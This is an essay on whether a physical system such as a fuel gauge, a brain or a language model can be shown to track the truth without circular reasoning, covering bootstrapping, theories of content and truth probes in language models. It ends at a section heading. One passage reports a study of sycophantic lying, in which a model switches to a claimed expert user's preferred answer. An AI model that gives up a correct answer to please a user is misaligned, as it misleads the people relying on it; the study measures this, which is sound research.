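# Can a Physical System Be Shown to Track the Truth Without Circularity?

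## What would count as showing that a physical system tells the truth

Brains, measuring instruments and trained computer models are physical systems, and people treat their outputs as information about the world. Can anyone show that such a system gets things right without relying on the system itself at some point? This question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and good reasons for belief.

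Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes a driver called Roxanne, an example he borrows from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel. She cannot see into her car's fuel tank, cannot remember whether she filled it recently, and has only the fuel gauge to go by. The gauge is in fact reliable, but as Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she has no justification for believing either that it is reliable or that it isn't. If the needle points to "full", what would show that it is right?

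Watching a fuel gauge for longer can't show that it is accurate, because a driver who counts each reading as the true level will find the gauge correct every time, however bad it is. If she weren't limited to watching it, she could push a dipstick into the tank, drive until the engine stops and see where the needle stands, or ask the garage. Each of these checks relies on her eyesight, her memory of the needle, or the mechanic's word being right. That is usually fine for a gauge, but it is much harder to say what would show that eyesight and memory are right, because any check would have to use them.

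### Reliability, tracking and calibration

An output is any state of a system that someone takes as an answer to a question, such as the position of a needle, a belief, a sentence on a screen, or a stated chance of rain. Reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are true, for a specified kind of question in a specified range of conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* defines a reliable process more loosely, as one that produces mostly true beliefs or a high ratio of true to false ones.

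The clauses about questions and conditions matter because a claim that a gauge is reliable is incomplete without them. Suppose a gauge is right to within an eighth of a tank on 96 of every 100 readings on level ground, and on 60 of every 100 on a steep slope. For a driver who parks on the slope one time in ten, the gauge is right 92.4% of the time. For a driver who parks there half the time, the same gauge is right 78% of the time. If the question changes to whether there are more than thirty litres in the tank, the figures change again.

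A system can also have a high share of true outputs by luck, or because somebody picked easy conditions. Tracking is a closer tie between output and fact. Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of it in 1981, in a text that Dancy (1988), in *Perceptual Knowledge*, reprints in abridged form. For a person S who truly believes that p, Nozick added two conditionals:

- If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
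- If p were true, S would believe that p.

When both conditionals hold, S's belief tracks the truth that p. Applied to the gauge, they say that the needle would not point to "full" if the tank were not full, and would if it were. The conditionals concern only the situations closest to the actual one, so it doesn't matter what the needle would do at the bottom of the sea.

Nozick requires that S would believe p if p were true. This condition excludes some true beliefs that are not knowledge, though it can seem redundant because p is true and S already believes it. In Nozick's example, psychologists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank and make him believe that he is floating in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not hold it if he were not in the tank. But he does not know it, because the psychologists could as easily have given him the opposite belief while he was in the tank.

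Whether a belief tracks the truth also depends on the surroundings. Someone who looks at a real barn in ordinary country tracks the fact that it is a barn. In a district full of papier-mâché copies, the same person's belief would not track that fact, because if the object were not a barn it might well be a copy, and the person would still take it for a barn. Nozick also had to hold the method fixed. A grandmother who sees that her grandson is well knows that he is well, even if the family would have lied to her had he been ill, because only what she would have believed *by looking at him* counts. For an instrument such as a fuel gauge, holding the method fixed means keeping the float, the wiring and the needle as they are and varying only the fuel level.

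A stopped clock shows that a system can be reliable without tracking the truth. Suppose the hands are stuck at four, and the only person who ever looks at the clock is a porter who glances up when the factory whistle blows at four. Every reading he takes is true, so the clock is 100% reliable for his question in his conditions. But it does not track the time, because if the whistle had blown at half past three, the hands would still have shown four.

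Calibration applies to outputs that are probabilities. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it gives 80% are true. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the long run. But his forecast is the same before wet days and dry ones, so nobody can use it to decide which day to take an umbrella. If he announced "no rain" every morning instead, he would be right on 70% of days without ever observing the weather. Suppose a second forecaster announces 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. Her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly, but she is badly calibrated because it never rains on the days she gives 60%. Her forecast is still much more useful than his once someone has noticed the pattern.

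### Being reliable, having warrant, convincing a doubter

Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to accept an output, even if the person who accepts it can't say what that is. Warrant and reliability can each exist without the other. A driver whose garage tested the gauge last week has good reason to believe it, even if the float sticks this morning. Roxanne seems to be in the opposite position, with a reliable gauge and no reason to trust it.

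Philosophers disagree about Roxanne, though. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. The version in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* also requires that the believer have no defeater, which is a reason that removes the justification, such as evidence that the gauge is faulty. Roxanne has no such evidence, so on this view her belief that the tank is full is justified.

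In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy and Delaplante (2011) draw on Stephen Wykstra's principle that a person may take the appearances to favour p only if it is reasonable for her to believe that they would probably be different, in some way she could notice, if p were false. Suppose someone with a heavy cold sniffs the milk and it does not smell sour. It would smell the same to her if it had gone off, so the smell gives her no reason to think the milk is good. Wykstra's principle is close to Nozick's conditional about falsity, but Nozick requires that the output would differ if p were false, while Wykstra requires that the person have reasonable grounds for thinking so. A good gauge can meet Nozick's condition while its owner fails Wykstra's, and much of the dispute over whether anyone can show a system to be reliable depends on which condition a writer has in mind.

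Convincing a doubter is a separate task. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes "epistemic showing", which takes a good argument with justified premises, from "dialectical showing", which takes an argument that a particular audience accepts as sound. A mechanic who has dipped the tank twenty times and compared the readings can show in the epistemic sense that the gauge works. If the customer thinks she made up the twenty dips, she can't show it to him in the dialectical sense, even though the gauge and her evidence are the same.

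*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) is about the prospects for "justifying, or being justified in accepting" claims that a source of belief is reliable. Justifying is something a person does, often in front of other people, while being justified is a condition a person may be in without having done anything. Nozick says he is not trying to convince the sceptic. He wants to explain how knowledge could exist even if the sceptic's possibilities are coherent. It would therefore be unfair to object that a sceptic can resist his account. The account also doesn't give anyone a way to find out which of their beliefs track the truth.

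### Three kinds of circle

"Circular" covers at least three different faults in an argument, if they are all faults. In logical circularity the conclusion is among the premises:

> The gauge is reliable, and the car is blue.
> Therefore the gauge is reliable.

Lemos (2005), in *Epistemology, Circularity in*, explains why this provides no justification. The argument could justify the conclusion only for someone who is justified in believing the premise, but that person already had the justification for the conclusion, so the argument adds nothing.

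Rule-circularity is the defence of a rule of inference by an argument that uses the rule:

> Inferences from the past to the future have mostly been correct.
> Therefore inferences from the past to the future will mostly be correct.

The premise here is about the past and the conclusion is about the future, so the conclusion is not among the premises. But moving from one to the other requires an inference from the past to the future, and someone who doubts such inferences has no reason to make it. Richard Fumerton, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, flatly rejects this move: "You cannot use induction to justify the reliability of induction!"

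Epistemic circularity is harder to spot. It is the defence of a source's reliability with premises that the person believes on the strength of that source:

> On each of the last ten days the gauge's reading matched the level in the tank.
> Therefore the gauge is reliable.

Whether these two lines are epistemically circular depends on how the driver learned the level. If she used a dipstick on each of the ten days, they report ordinary evidence, though perhaps a little thin. If she read the level from the gauge, they are epistemically circular, even though the words are the same. The circularity lies in someone's attempt to support the conclusion from those premises, so finding it requires asking where the premises came from, not just reading the argument. Alston's test is to keep challenging the premises. A person whose argument is epistemically circular will eventually have to defend them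 by appealing to the reliability of the source.

Critics accused Descartes of circularity when he defended the truth of whatever he clearly and distinctly perceived, using premises he accepted because he clearly and distinctly perceived them. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared such arguments to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

Alston thought that an epistemically circular argument could still justify its conclusion if the source it relies on is in fact reliable, but Bondy and Delaplante tentatively conclude that it never can. The dispute continues because nobody has an obvious way to argue for the reliability of perception or memory as a whole without this circularity. One faculty can check another, but then the same question arises about the faculty that did the checking.

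### The problem of the criterion

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, the general form of this worry comes down from Sextus Empiricus, who presented it as a major issue between the sceptics of Plato's Academy and the Stoics. In a note in *The Problem of the Criterion*, Chisholm (1982) quotes a later version by Montaigne that fits physical systems especially well. Montaigne argues that to judge appearances we need an instrument, to verify the instrument we need a demonstration, and to verify the demonstration we need an instrument.

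Two premises are enough to produce the trouble.

- *Reliability First*: nobody can know that an output of a source is true without first knowing that the source is reliable.
- *Outputs First*: nobody can know that a source is reliable without first knowing that some of its outputs are true.

Reliability First is a stricter form of Stewart Cohen's 2002 principle KR, which says that a source can give a person knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Reliability First requires the person to know this before gaining knowledge from the source, whereas KR also allows the person to gain both pieces of knowledge together. Coherentists accept that this happens, because they hold that beliefs become justified all at once by how well the whole body of them fits together.

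Such principles are appealing in the gauge case. As Barnett describes the thought, a driver who trusts the reading treats it as a guide to the truth, and if she doesn't also believe that it is reliable, her practice conflicts with her opinions. But Lemos notes that young children and animals seem to know a lot by perception while knowing almost nothing about perception. This is a serious objection to KR as a general principle, although it leaves open what an adult should say once she has raised the question of reliability.

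Now suppose that Roxanne knows from the gauge that the tank is full. By Reliability First, she already knew that the gauge was reliable. By Outputs First, she knew even earlier that some of its readings were true. If she learned this from the gauge, she knew the gauge was reliable before she knew it was reliable, which is impossible. If she learned it by looking into the tank, Reliability First requires that she already knew her eyes were reliable, and Outputs First requires that she knew before that, perhaps by touch, that some of her visual impressions were true, and so on back. Every piece of knowledge requires an earlier one. But a person has only ever come to know finitely many things, so at least one of them had none before it. The premises rule this out, so neither Roxanne nor anyone else knows that any source is reliable or that any output is true.

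Outputs First is probably too strong. An engineer can know from a gauge's design that it is reliable without ever having checked a reading against a tank. But she knows the design by reading drawings and measuring parts, so she still relies on the outputs of other sources. The sceptical result still follows from a weaker version of Outputs First, which says that knowledge of any source's reliability rests on some earlier output of some source.

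The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The more popular choice is to reject Reliability First and hold that eyes can give knowledge before anyone has investigated whether they are reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* names nine philosophers who reject KR, including Alston, Nozick and Alvin Goldman. Cohen calls knowledge gained this way "basic knowledge". But without KR, a person can apparently use a source's own outputs to conclude that the source is reliable, so Roxanne could certify her gauge by reading it. This problem is part of the dilemma that Wright (2011) discusses in *Frictional Coherentism*.

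Anyone who rejects Outputs First, including its weaker form, holds that a person can know a source to be reliable, or at least have a right to rely on it, without drawing on the output of any source. Reid's first principles and Crispin Wright's "entitlement", a right to rely on something without first gathering evidence for it, are both attempts of this sort. Such attempts must explain why one starting point deserves this standing and another does not. Chisholm presses a version of this difficulty against philosophers he calls methodists, who begin with a general criterion of knowledge and use it to sort particular beliefs. He complains that Locke, who held that a credible belief must bear certain relations to sensation, never explained how he had arrived at that criterion. Chisholm himself prefers to begin with particular things that people plainly know, such as that this is a hand, and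 to work out the criteria from those. He admits that he has no argument for beginning there that a methodist or a sceptic would have to accept: "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question."

The remaining option is to accept scepticism. Chisholm thinks that the sceptic begs the question as much as anyone, by assuming that neither kind of knowledge can come first. That may be a little unfair to the sceptic, who could take both premises from his opponents and show what follows from them. But if Roxanne cannot know the level from an untested gauge, then on the sceptic's reasoning she cannot know it from a tested gauge or a dipstick either, and she has no better claim to knowledge with a good gauge than with a broken one.

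## How a brain state or a machine's output comes to be true or false at all

A fuel gauge can be wrong only because its needle means something, whereas a twig lying at the same angle isn't wrong about anything. People gave the gauge its meaning when they painted the dial, but nobody assigned a meaning in this way to the firing of a neuron or a voltage inside a computer. Something else has to determine what such a state means, which philosophers call its content. Until that is settled, nobody can work out what share of the system's outputs are true.

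### Information, function and interpretation

One proposal starts from lawful dependence. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

> P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. His own example is a gas gauge. Its reading carries the information that there is gas left only if, given that reading, the probability of there being gas left is 1. He refuses to settle for 0.9 because he wants information to survive copying. If B has a probability of 0.91 given C, and A has a probability of 0.91 given B, the probability of A given C can fall below 0.9, so the information would vanish somewhere along a chain in which no single link had lost it.

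Information in this sense can't be false. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. If content were just the information a state carries, the reading of a gauge stuck at "full" on an empty tank would not be false, because it would have no content.

Dretske uses learning to explain how a brain state can be false. While a creature learns, the state acquires the role of carrying a certain kind of information, which becomes its content. Later, the state can occur without carrying that information. Suppose a toddler learns to recognise dogs, and a year later a fox at dusk sets off the same brain state. She falsely believes that there is a dog. As Stephen Stich summarises Dretske's later version, a state represents F if it indicates F and has the function of indicating F.

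But why does her state mean *dog* and not *dog or fox at dusk*? A fox at dusk would have set it off during the lessons too, if one had come by. If her state means *dog or fox at dusk*, she was right about the fox and there is again no error. This is the disjunction problem, a name that *Covariance II* credits to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

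Ruth Millikan (1984) looks instead at what the users of a signal do with it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between producers and consumers with a monkey's alarm call. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. If they dive into the bushes, and this helps them survive when there is an eagle overhead, the call means that there is an eagle.

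The usual test case is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. The mechanism behind the snap survived because enough of what it caught was food. On Millikan's account, the state in the frog's brain therefore means roughly "food there", and it is false when the thing is a lead pellet. Error requires only that the state sometimes fails to do what earlier states of its kind were selected for.

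However, selection also favoured frogs that snapped at small dark things, since those things were usually food. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has convincingly explained why the frog's brain state means one and not the other. The frog's reliability depends heavily on which it means. Suppose that 95 of its 100 snaps in a pond are at flies and 5 are at drifting seeds. If the state means "food", the frog is 95% reliable there, and if it means "small dark thing", it is 100% reliable. In a laboratory where someone flicks inedible pellets past it, the figures are 0% and 100%.

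Donald Davidson held that a speaker's words and beliefs have whatever content a fully informed interpreter would assign in making the best overall sense of her. Suppose a woman says "there's the postman" when a man in a blue jacket is delivering leaflets. An interpreter could take "postman" to mean anyone in a blue jacket, which would make her right. But she also goes out to collect her letters and looks puzzled when there aren't any. Her behavior makes more sense if she means "postman" in the ordinary way and has made one mistake.

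### Could content guarantee truth?

If having content required a system to be mostly right, there would be a way to establish reliability without a track record. Millikan's account doesn't require this. Nine alarm calls in ten could be false alarms and the call would still mean "eagle", provided the tenth was what kept the listeners alive. Davidson's account may require it, and he argued in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) that it does:

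1. An interpreter begins without knowing what the speaker means or what she believes. He can observe only which sentences she accepts, and in what circumstances.
2. Which sentences she accepts depends on both, so he can work out her meanings only by assuming something about her beliefs.
3. The assumption he needs is charity, which is that she is mostly right about plain matters. If she accepts "es regnet" when it rains, he takes it to mean that it is raining. If he assumed that she was usually wrong about the weather, it could mean almost anything.
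4. There is nothing more to meaning and belief than a fully informed interpreter could find out.
5. So most of her beliefs are true.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the principle of charity applies only to certain kinds of questions. An interpreter starts with questions like whether there are chairs in the room, rather than questions about monetary policy.

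Charity may secure only agreement, though. Steps 1 to 3 show that the interpreter must judge most of the speaker's beliefs true, but the interpreter could be wrong. Two people who both think that the sun circles the earth and that bad air causes fevers can interpret each other very charitably. Davidson replied that an interpreter who knew everything would also have to judge most of the speaker's beliefs true, and would not be mistaken. But this assumes that such an interpreter could interpret the speaker by charity. That would be possible only if the speaker's beliefs fitted the world fairly well, which is what a sceptic doubts.

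Even if the argument works, it does little to show that a particular source is reliable on a stated kind of question. Charity applies to a person's beliefs taken together, so someone could be right about thousands of ordinary objects and still be wrong about every fuel gauge they read.

Hilary Putnam's argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), concerns a brain in a vat whose nerve endings receive signals from a computer, so that it seems to lead an ordinary life. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, notes that people usually take this for an updated version of Descartes's demon. Putnam relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* calls semantic externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For a brain that has always been in a vat, the argument runs:

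1. A word refers to a thing only if its use has a suitable causal connection to that thing.
2. The brain's word "vat" has no such connection to real vats. At most it refers to the simulated vats in its experience, or to the computer states behind them.
3. So if I am such a brain, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" says that I am a *simulated* brain in a vat. That is false, because in the simulation I have a body.
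4. If I am not such a brain, the sentence is false in the ordinary way.
5. Either way, "I am not a brain in a vat" is true when I say it.
6. That sentence means that I am not a brain in a vat. So I am not.

The last step requires me to know what my own sentence means. Many critics reply that if causes outside my head fix what my words mean, I can't know what they mean. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, rejects this reply, though he thinks Putnam's argument for the causal theory creates a separate problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is far from clear what the brain-in-a-vat argument proves.

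A recent switch is a harder case. Suppose surgeons move Roxanne's brain into a vat tonight. Her word "tree" refers to trees because she has lived among them for thirty years, and it will still refer to them tomorrow. If she then believes that there is a tree in front of her, she will be wrong. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings will be false, although she will still be right about arithmetic and her childhood. Putnam's argument can't rule this out, because its second step fails for her. Davidson's doesn't obviously help either, since an interpreter who knew her history would probably say that she was deceived.

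The same thing can happen to much simpler systems. Some bacteria have internal magnets that, in the northern hemisphere, pull them down towards water with little oxygen. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* observe that oxygen does not cause the magnets' direction. But the bacteria need low oxygen, so on Millikan's account the pull means that there is little oxygen that way. If someone carries a bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the magnets pull it up towards the oxygen. The content is the same, but it is now regularly false. So even if content did guarantee truth in the surroundings where a system acquired it, someone would still have to find out whether the surroundings had changed.

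### Whether a language model's words refer

A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It may never have had a camera or a hand, so it is natural to doubt that its word "apple" refers to apples. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) respond to this doubt in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by adapting an example from Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while a student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the result.

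Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read. He still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from has the same history, so a model's lack of experience is no special obstacle to its words referring. Whether they refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen think the model looks closer to Luke than to the ants, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

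*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as others have used it. Mandelkern and Linzen can reject a stronger requirement, that the speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke refers to Peano even though his beliefs fit Gödel. But Luke does intend to use the name as other people do, so his case doesn't count against Kripke's requirement. The main dispute seems to be whether a model has even that intention.

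In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask a related question, which is how the vectors (long lists of numbers) that language models compute with could be about anything in the world. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they distinguish referential grounding, a connection to things outside the model, from sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. They answer that historical and causal relations give some models referential grounding even if they were trained only on text, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023). They don't claim that such models understand anything. Reference wouldn't make the models reliable either, since a model whose word "Peano" refers to Peano can still repeat Luke's mistake.

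### Classifiers that look for truth inside a model

A model's output can be false even if some internal state registers the truth. Researchers look for such states by training small classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer. They give the model statements already labelled true or false and fit a weighted sum of activations that separates the two groups. The weights define a "truth direction". The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one.

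Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for treating such a state as a belief. *Accuracy* requires that the state be right where the model should know the answer, which they connect to Davidson's principle of charity. This is easy to satisfy, but a state that satisfies it may be tracking one of the many other properties that coincide with truth on any practical set of examples, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In their earlier work, a classifier that was over 80% accurate on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not".

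*Coherence* requires the state to be logically consistent and to persist when a sentence is reworded. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained classifiers at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In their main model, a classifier trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from the fourth layer onward. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored about 0 between the fourth and tenth layers. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country match, and a match makes a sentence true without "not" but false with it. In the middle layers, the same training produced a classifier that worked on both kinds of sentence.

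In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation. Their classifiers scored at least 0.96 on plain statements for an 8-billion-parameter model, but scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text. They trained and tested the classifiers on the altered statements, so the drop wasn't just a failure to transfer from plain wording. Scores also fell on questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form.

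*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the state work across subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, classifiers trained on simple statements carried over well to logical combinations and short question-answering. But Poulis and colleagues found that a classifier trained on counting how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations held more information than the first classifier could use.

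Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a 70-billion-parameter model on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Classifiers trained on one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the others. The researchers then tested sycophantic lying. They asked the model a science question, asked it again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer, and counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Classifiers trained on the other kinds scored about 0.55 on this test. Some of the switches may not have been lies, since the model might have changed its estimate in deference to the supposed expert.

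When Ying and colleagues trained one classifier on all their kinds of statement together, it did well on all of them. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that mixed training did not fix the failures, but its mixture left out the target task. These results are compatible because a common direction may exist even if nobody can find it without examples from the subject they want to test.

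*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, the directions for a science exam, a biology exam and a test of common misconceptions were mostly close to perpendicular. This is weaker evidence against a common direction than it looks, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles explained only 56% of the variation in how well classifiers transferred, while a measure that ignores directions in which the activations barely vary explained 98%.

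*Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. Ying and colleagues tested this by shifting activations along the directions they had found. Shifting them along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse. So the direction that best meets the uniformity requirement may not contribute to making the outputs true.

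These models are all small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may behave differently. To test a classifier on a new kind of question, researchers need statements of that kind that they already know to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein would like to know what a model believes about string theory or the economy of 2050, but nobody has such statements for those subjects.

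## Checking a system against its own outputs

When nobody has an independent set of right answers, people may be tempted to use the system's own outputs instead. The obvious argument of this kind for trusting sense perception is that it has been right so far.

### Alston's track-record argument

Alston sets the argument out roughly like this:

1. At one time, a person formed the perceptual belief that *p*, and *p* was true.
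2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that *q*, and *q* was true.
3. The same goes for most of a large and carefully chosen sample of perceptual beliefs.
4. Therefore sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

The record doesn't have to be perfect. Alston imagines that 97% of the beliefs in the sample turn out to be true.

The second half of each premise is the problem. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I am using my eyes. A camera could record the scene, but somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston imagines a science of ecology so advanced that it could work out where the goldfinch must have been, as astronomers worked out the position of Neptune before anyone had seen it. That science would still depend on observations, both for its laws and for the facts about this particular garden. The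 successful predictions that perception leads to don't help either, since someone has to look to see whether they came true.

Alston's view that such an argument can still justify its conclusion depends on what he requires of the premises. He holds that a perceptual belief is justified if it rests on how things appear to the senses and the person has no strong enough reason to reject it. She relies on her senses to collect the premises, but she doesn't first need a justified belief that perception is reliable. So she can be justified in believing the premises before she is justified in believing the conclusion, and the premises can then support it. If perception is reliable, she ends up with a justified belief that it is, even if she notices the circle and becomes uneasy.

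Alston accepts that the argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts perception, because that person would doubt the premises too. It can only lead someone who already relies on her senses in practice to believe explicitly that they are reliable.

By 1993 Alston was less happy with this result. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complains that it is "to offer a stone instead of bread." If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, a gazer can also use a track-record argument to show that it is. She looks into the ball to learn what happened yesterday, finds that yesterday's visions were correct, and adds them to the record. These two arguments don't help someone decide whether to trust her eyes or the ball, because each source is used to support its own reliability. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) quotes Alston making the same complaint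 in later work, and argues that his view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

### Roxanne and easy knowledge

Perception is a hard case partly because there is nothing else to check it with. Vogel's story about Roxanne removes that excuse. She could use a dipstick, but she decides to find out whether her fuel gauge is reliable just by reading it:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
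3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days, at various fuel levels.
5. So the gauge has been right every time.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

*Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* explains that a reliabilist seems committed to approving every step. Her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, so the first two lines meet the reliabilist's standard, and the rest is deduction and ordinary induction. Vogel calls the procedure bootstrapping. He thinks it obvious that nobody can learn that a gauge is reliable this way, and concludes that reliabilism is false.

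The problem arises even without induction. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne already knows her gauge is either reliable or always wrong, so she needs only one reading. If the gauge is right this time, it isn't always wrong, so it must be reliable.

A reliabilist can reply that bootstrapping is itself an unreliable process, since someone using it would judge a broken gauge reliable as readily as a good one. But she must then explain why Roxanne's process counts as "bootstrapping" rather than "generalising from the readings of an accurate gauge", which sounds much more reliable. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* answers that reliabilists need a principled way to classify processes anyway. That is true, but the reply depends on having such a way, and nobody has yet agreed on one.

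The problem also arises without reliabilism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes someone who has no idea whether his colour vision works. A friend across the room holds up coloured cards. The first card looks red to him, so he concludes that it is red, and therefore that his colour vision got it right. After enough cards, he concludes that his colour vision is reliable. This reasoning requires only the view that an experience justifies a belief unless there is some reason to distrust it, which James Pryor calls dogmatism.

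Cohen argues that the same thing can happen on any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the person has any justification for thinking the source reliable. He calls this the problem of easy knowledge. It can arise from a single observation, without a series of cards. If a table looks red, someone might conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is not a white table under a red light, even though a white table under a red light would have looked exactly the same.

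The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Van Cleve's objection that coherentism doesn't avoid the problem either, because a coherentist can still go through the same steps. The only difference is that the coherentist gains knowledge of every line at once.

Jonathan Weisberg argues that bootstrapping also threatens theories that require a justified belief in reliability from the start. Someone who already knows that her gauge is fairly reliable could count its apparent successes and conclude that it is extremely reliable. Cohen replies that her earlier knowledge prevents this. If she knows that the gauge is right 90% of the time and that its errors are independent, the chance that ten readings are all correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so she isn't justified in assuming that they all are.

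### Putting numbers on the gauge

Suppose the gauge shows only whether the tank is more than half full, and there is a 50% chance that it is. Roxanne thinks the gauge is equally likely to be 95% accurate or 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin flip. To update the odds that the gauge is 95% accurate, she multiplies them by the probability of what she observes if it is 95% accurate, divided by the probability of the same observation if it is 50% accurate.

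Comparing a gauge's reading with itself can't show whether the gauge is good, because the reading will agree with itself either way. The likelihood ratio is 1/1, so odds that start at 1 to 1 stay there after any number of comparisons.

Now suppose she has a dipstick that she knows to be 90% accurate, and that its errors have nothing to do with the gauge's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. For a good gauge the probability of this is

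> 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

and for a useless one it is

> 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50.

Each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.72. Ten agreements out of ten give odds of about 227 to 1 (1.72¹⁰) that the gauge is good, while nine agreements and one disagreement give only about 37 to 1. The dipstick test can support the gauge because it could also have counted against it.

A third possibility is to read the same gauge twice while the fuel level stays the same. If its errors are independent from one reading to the next, a 95% accurate gauge will agree with itself with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, while a random one will do so half the time. Agreement is therefore evidence that the gauge isn't random, and it can be checked without a dipstick. But a gauge that is wrong 95% of the time also agrees with itself with probability 0.905, so agreement can't distinguish it from the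 accurate one.

| Check | Agreement if 95% accurate | If 50% accurate | If 5% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading against itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge against a 90% accurate dipstick | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Two readings with independent errors | 0.905 | 0.50 | 0.905 |

Repeated readings can reveal that a gauge is erratic, but they can't distinguish a gauge that is usually right from one that is usually wrong. Similarly, Cohen concedes that if the cards had kept changing colour as he looked, he would have had some reason to distrust his eyes, so the stable colours are some evidence that his eyes are reliable. But if red things always looked green to him, the test would not have revealed it.

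Before Roxanne looks at the gauge, the chance that its next reading will be correct is 0.725, halfway between 0.95 and 0.50. Seeing the needle point to "more than half" doesn't change this. Her original mistake is to treat the reading as certainly correct, as if she had opened the tank. If she had seen ten readings that she knew were correct, each would have multiplied the odds that the gauge is reliable by 0.95/0.50, and those odds would now be about 613 to 1.

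A reliabilist can object to this calculation, though, because it assumes that Roxanne's evidence is only the position of the needle. If reading a good gauge gives her the fuel level as evidence, then 613 to 1 is the right answer. The calculation shows what a defender of bootstrapping has to accept, but it doesn't by itself show that Roxanne's evidence is limited to the needle's position.

The dipstick calculation itself assumes that she knows how accurate the dipstick is. If it were only 50% accurate, the probability of agreement would be 0.50 however accurate the gauge was, so agreement would be no evidence about the gauge. Melchior raises this problem for a pair of thermometers in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*. Someone can use the second to check the first, but their agreement doesn't rule out that both are inaccurate. A gauge that is right 5% of the time and a dipstick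 that is right 10% of the time would also agree with probability 0.86.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Most philosophers in this debate agree that Roxanne hasn't learned that her gauge is reliable. They disagree about why.

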